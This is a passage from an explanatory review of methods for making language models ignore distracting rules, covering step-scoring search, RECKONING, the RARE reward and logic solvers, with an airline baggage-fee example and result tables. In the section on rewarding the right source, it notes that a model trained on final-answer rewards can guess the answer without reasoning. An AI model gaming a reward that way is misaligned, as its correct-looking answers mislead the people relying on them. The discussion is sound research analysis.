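### Scoring each step before taking the next

The search columns in the table show results for a method used while the model solves a problem. The model proposes several possible next steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution. The search keeps the highest-scoring ones, extends them, and repeats until it has a full solution. Yang and colleagues trained the process reward model on correct solutions and on copies to which they had added distractors or arithmetic mistakes.

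In Ana's case, the candidate next steps after "Ana is a priority member" might be that she checks two bags free, that she checks one bag free, and that she may use the lounge. A good scorer would rank the lounge step low because, although valid, it doesn't help find the fee. It could reject the one-bag step only if it detected that D2 covers domestic flights.

Search helped more on long problems than on short ones. The largest gain was 6.29 percentage points, when search raised accuracy after medium training from 7.2% to 13.5% on problems with 16 to 22 steps. The best combination, hard training with search, still solved fewer than a quarter of these problems.

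The longer problems differed from the training problems only in length, although Yang and colleagues call them "out of domain". Their sentences and distractors followed the same patterns.

### Putting the rules into the weights

Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) introduced *RECKONING*, a method that takes the rules out of the input altogether. They observed that a model carries a vast amount of irrelevant training text in its weights without being obviously distracted by it, and wondered whether supplied facts and rules would also distract less if the model first memorised them.

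For each set of rules $K$, the method makes a temporary copy of the model's weights $\theta$ and updates it a few times:

$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_n,K)$$

$L$ measures how badly the model predicts the text of the rules, and $\alpha$ is the size of each update. The updated copy then reads only the question. An outer round of training adjusts the starting weights so that the copy can answer questions about a set it has memorised and reproduce the facts and rules each question needs.

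On ProofWriter without distractors, GPT-2 scored over 99% whether it used RECKONING or read the facts and rules in its input. With all the available distractors, about seven per question, it scored 82.5% with RECKONING and 70.9% without it.

Storing the rules in the weights and training the model to reproduce the relevant material both seem to have helped. When Chen and colleagues stored the rules in the weights but trained the model only to answer questions, accuracy with distractors fell by about 18 points, to the level of a model that had memorised unrelated facts. A model that was trained to reproduce the relevant material but read everything in its input also did worse than the full method.

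GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version gained only about 5 points on the hardest setting. The training and test distractors also came from the same dataset. The result is mainly of historical interest, but the importance of teaching a model what is relevant has come up again in work on reasoning models.

### Rewarding the right source

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it without reasoning correctly. Ana's fee is zero, so a model that ignores the rules and guesses "zero" gets full reward, while one that correctly picks G2 but then miscounts her bags gets none.

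*Lost in the Noise* proposes a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) to deal with this. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked reference section. A second model compares that section with the correct source and gives an extra reward if they match. In Ana's case, the model would earn the extra reward by quoting the gold rules, even if it got the fee wrong.

The training data, called NoisyInstruct, combines questions and answers with hints, distractors, both or neither. The distractors are random documents, random chats and hard negatives, as in NoisyBench, but they contain no examples from that test.

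Three models trained in this way, and the paper compares the results with two other approaches. One is a prompting method designed to help models find relevant material in a large collection. The other is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. The paper again reports harmonic means, so the table gives ordinary means over the 11 datasets. All the inputs contain hard negatives:

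| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Final-answer reward | Final-answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

In all three models, RARE added 2 to 3 points beyond the gain from the final-answer reward. The final-answer reward produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models but almost none in the largest, which gained only 2.4 points in total.

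The paper's percentages look much more impressive. It reports a 306% gain for the DeepSeek model, whose initial harmonic mean was tiny because of its low retail score. It also reports a 55.4% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, based on a printed harmonic mean of 55.5. The scores in that row actually give a harmonic mean of 44.6, which makes the gain 25%.

The training curves support the explanation behind RARE, since the share of solutions in which a distractor derailed the reasoning fell steadily during training. But the evidence is weakest on the tasks most relevant to rules, the retail and airline tasks, where an agent has to follow a company's policy. On these, RARE usually scored within 2.5 points of training with the final-answer reward alone.

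### Where prompting and imitation failed

The prompting method changed the two Qwen models' averages by about a point. It helped the DeepSeek model with hard negatives, but lowered its harmonic mean from 23.0 to 16.7 with random chats. *Lost in the Noise* also tested three methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt or keep notes on what has worked, but they had little effect. They sometimes removed information needed for the task, and they depend on language models that distractors can also mislead.

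Supervised fine-tuning lowered the averages in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had.

This seems to contradict GSM-DC, where imitating example solutions worked very well. The results probably differ because the models in *Lost in the Noise* had more existing abilities to preserve. Yang and colleagues tested their model only on the kind of problem it had trained on. The models in *Lost in the Noise* could already reason at length about many subjects and were tested on 11 datasets, so training that disturbed their usual way of reasoning could do more harm than good. Bao and colleagues' training for contradictions also reached perfect scores, but only on problems from its own template.

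### Handing the inference to a solver

A logic solver removes the need to train a model to ignore irrelevant rules. The language model translates the rules and facts into formulas, and the solver works out what follows. Ana's two gold rules and one of the distractors might become:

$$\text{gold}(x)\rightarrow\text{priority}(x)$$

$$\text{priority}(x)\wedge\text{abroad}(x)\rightarrow\text{free}(x,2)$$

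$$\text{priority}(x)\wedge\text{domestic}(x)\rightarrow\text{free}(x,1)$$

What the solver concludes about Ana depends on what the translation contains:

| Input to the solver | Result for Ana |
|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | Two free bags |
| D1, D2 and D3 added | Two free bags, and lounge access |
| D2 added, but the translation omits "domestic" | One free bag and two free bags |
| Ana's flight translated as "international" instead of "abroad" | No free bags derived |
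| D4 added | The second bag is free and costs 40 dollars |
| D4 present, G2 missing | The second bag costs 40 dollars |

Adding a thousand correctly translated irrelevant rules would not change the second row. The next two rows contain translation errors, which the solver cannot detect. It treats "international" and "abroad" as unrelated terms unless another formula connects them.

Some translation errors don't change the answer to the current case. If the model leaves "abroad" out of G2, Ana still gets the right fee, but the next priority member on a domestic flight gets two free bags instead of one.

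Irrelevant rules can cause errors before the solver starts, when the rules are translated into formal logic. If each of 100 rules has a 1% chance of a faulty translation, the chance that all of them are correct is 37%. Not every fault affects the answer, but an unreadable formula can stop the solver from running. This is why formal methods lost more accuracy than ordinary-language reasoning when Hoppe and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to LogicBench.

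An airline could avoid much of this by translating its rulebook into formulas once and having people check them, so that the model translates only the facts of each case. This approach works less well when the cases are messy. *RIMRULE* uses symbolic forms only to search for rules and gives the model the rules in plain English, because it describes purely symbolic application as too brittle for noisy requests.

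Checking the formulas does not remove false rules such as D4. If someone adds the constraint that no bag can be both free and charged, the solver can report the contradiction in the fifth row, but not the withdrawn charge in the last row, because nothing there contradicts it.

### What the remedies cost

Some of these methods need access to a model's weights, which rules them out for an airline that uses a closed commercial model. Others move the cost from training to each question. The last column shows what differed between the material a method learned from and the test:

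| Remedy | Preparation | Extra work per question | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged hierarchy | Solved problems and hand-made tags | Reading the whole library | Longer problems |
| Symbolic fields | Failed attempts with correct solutions, and hand-made fields | Translating the query into fields | Tools not seen before |
| DynaRule | Training with the gold rules marked at each step | Comparing each search with all stored rules | Rules from the same program |
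| IRFT | Training on synthetic string tasks | None | Different subjects |
| GSM-DC training | Training on 30,000 synthetic problems | None | Longer chains |
| GSM-DC search | Training a step scorer | Writing and scoring several candidates per step | Longer chains |
| RECKONING | Training to memorise and answer | Updating the weights for each new set of rules | Other problems from the same dataset |
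| RARE | Reinforcement learning with a judge model | None | Different tasks, same kinds of distractor |
| Logic solver | Translating and checking the rules | Translating the facts | No training involved |

DynaRule is demanding to train but takes little compute to run, because it stores each rule as one memory entry instead of a whole sentence. Suppose there are 1,000 rules of 15 tokens each and a question of 100 tokens. If the rules and question are all in the input, comparing every token with every other takes about 228 million comparisons per layer ($15{,}100^2$). DynaRule compares the 100 question tokens with 1,100 entries, which takes 110,000 comparisons. This count excludes encoding the rules, which has to happen only once.

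RECKONING saves time only when many questions share one set of rules. With four updates, it took 0.97 seconds to answer a single question, compared with 0.19 seconds for a model that read the material in its input. For 18 questions about the same material, RECKONING took 1.48 seconds and the other model took 2.04 seconds, because the other model reread the whole text for each question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that saving the results of the first reading would probably make that model faster, so RECKONING's advantage may be smaller in practice.

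### Distractors unlike those in training

IRFT had the biggest difference between training and testing. It trained models on strings of characters, tested them on subjects such as criminal law, and reported gains of only 3 to 4 points. RARE's training also carried over to new tasks, but with the same three kinds of distractor. DynaRule and GSM-DC achieved larger gains on tests that used the same sentence patterns as their training.

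None of these experiments trained a model on unrelated rules and then tested it on near misses. A model could learn to skip any rule whose wording looks unrelated, like the one on meal vouchers. Doing so would not help it with the domestic-flight rule, and would make it miss the January-sale rule. A fair test would train a model only on distractors like the meal-voucher rule, then test it on both the domestic-flight rule and the January-sale rule.
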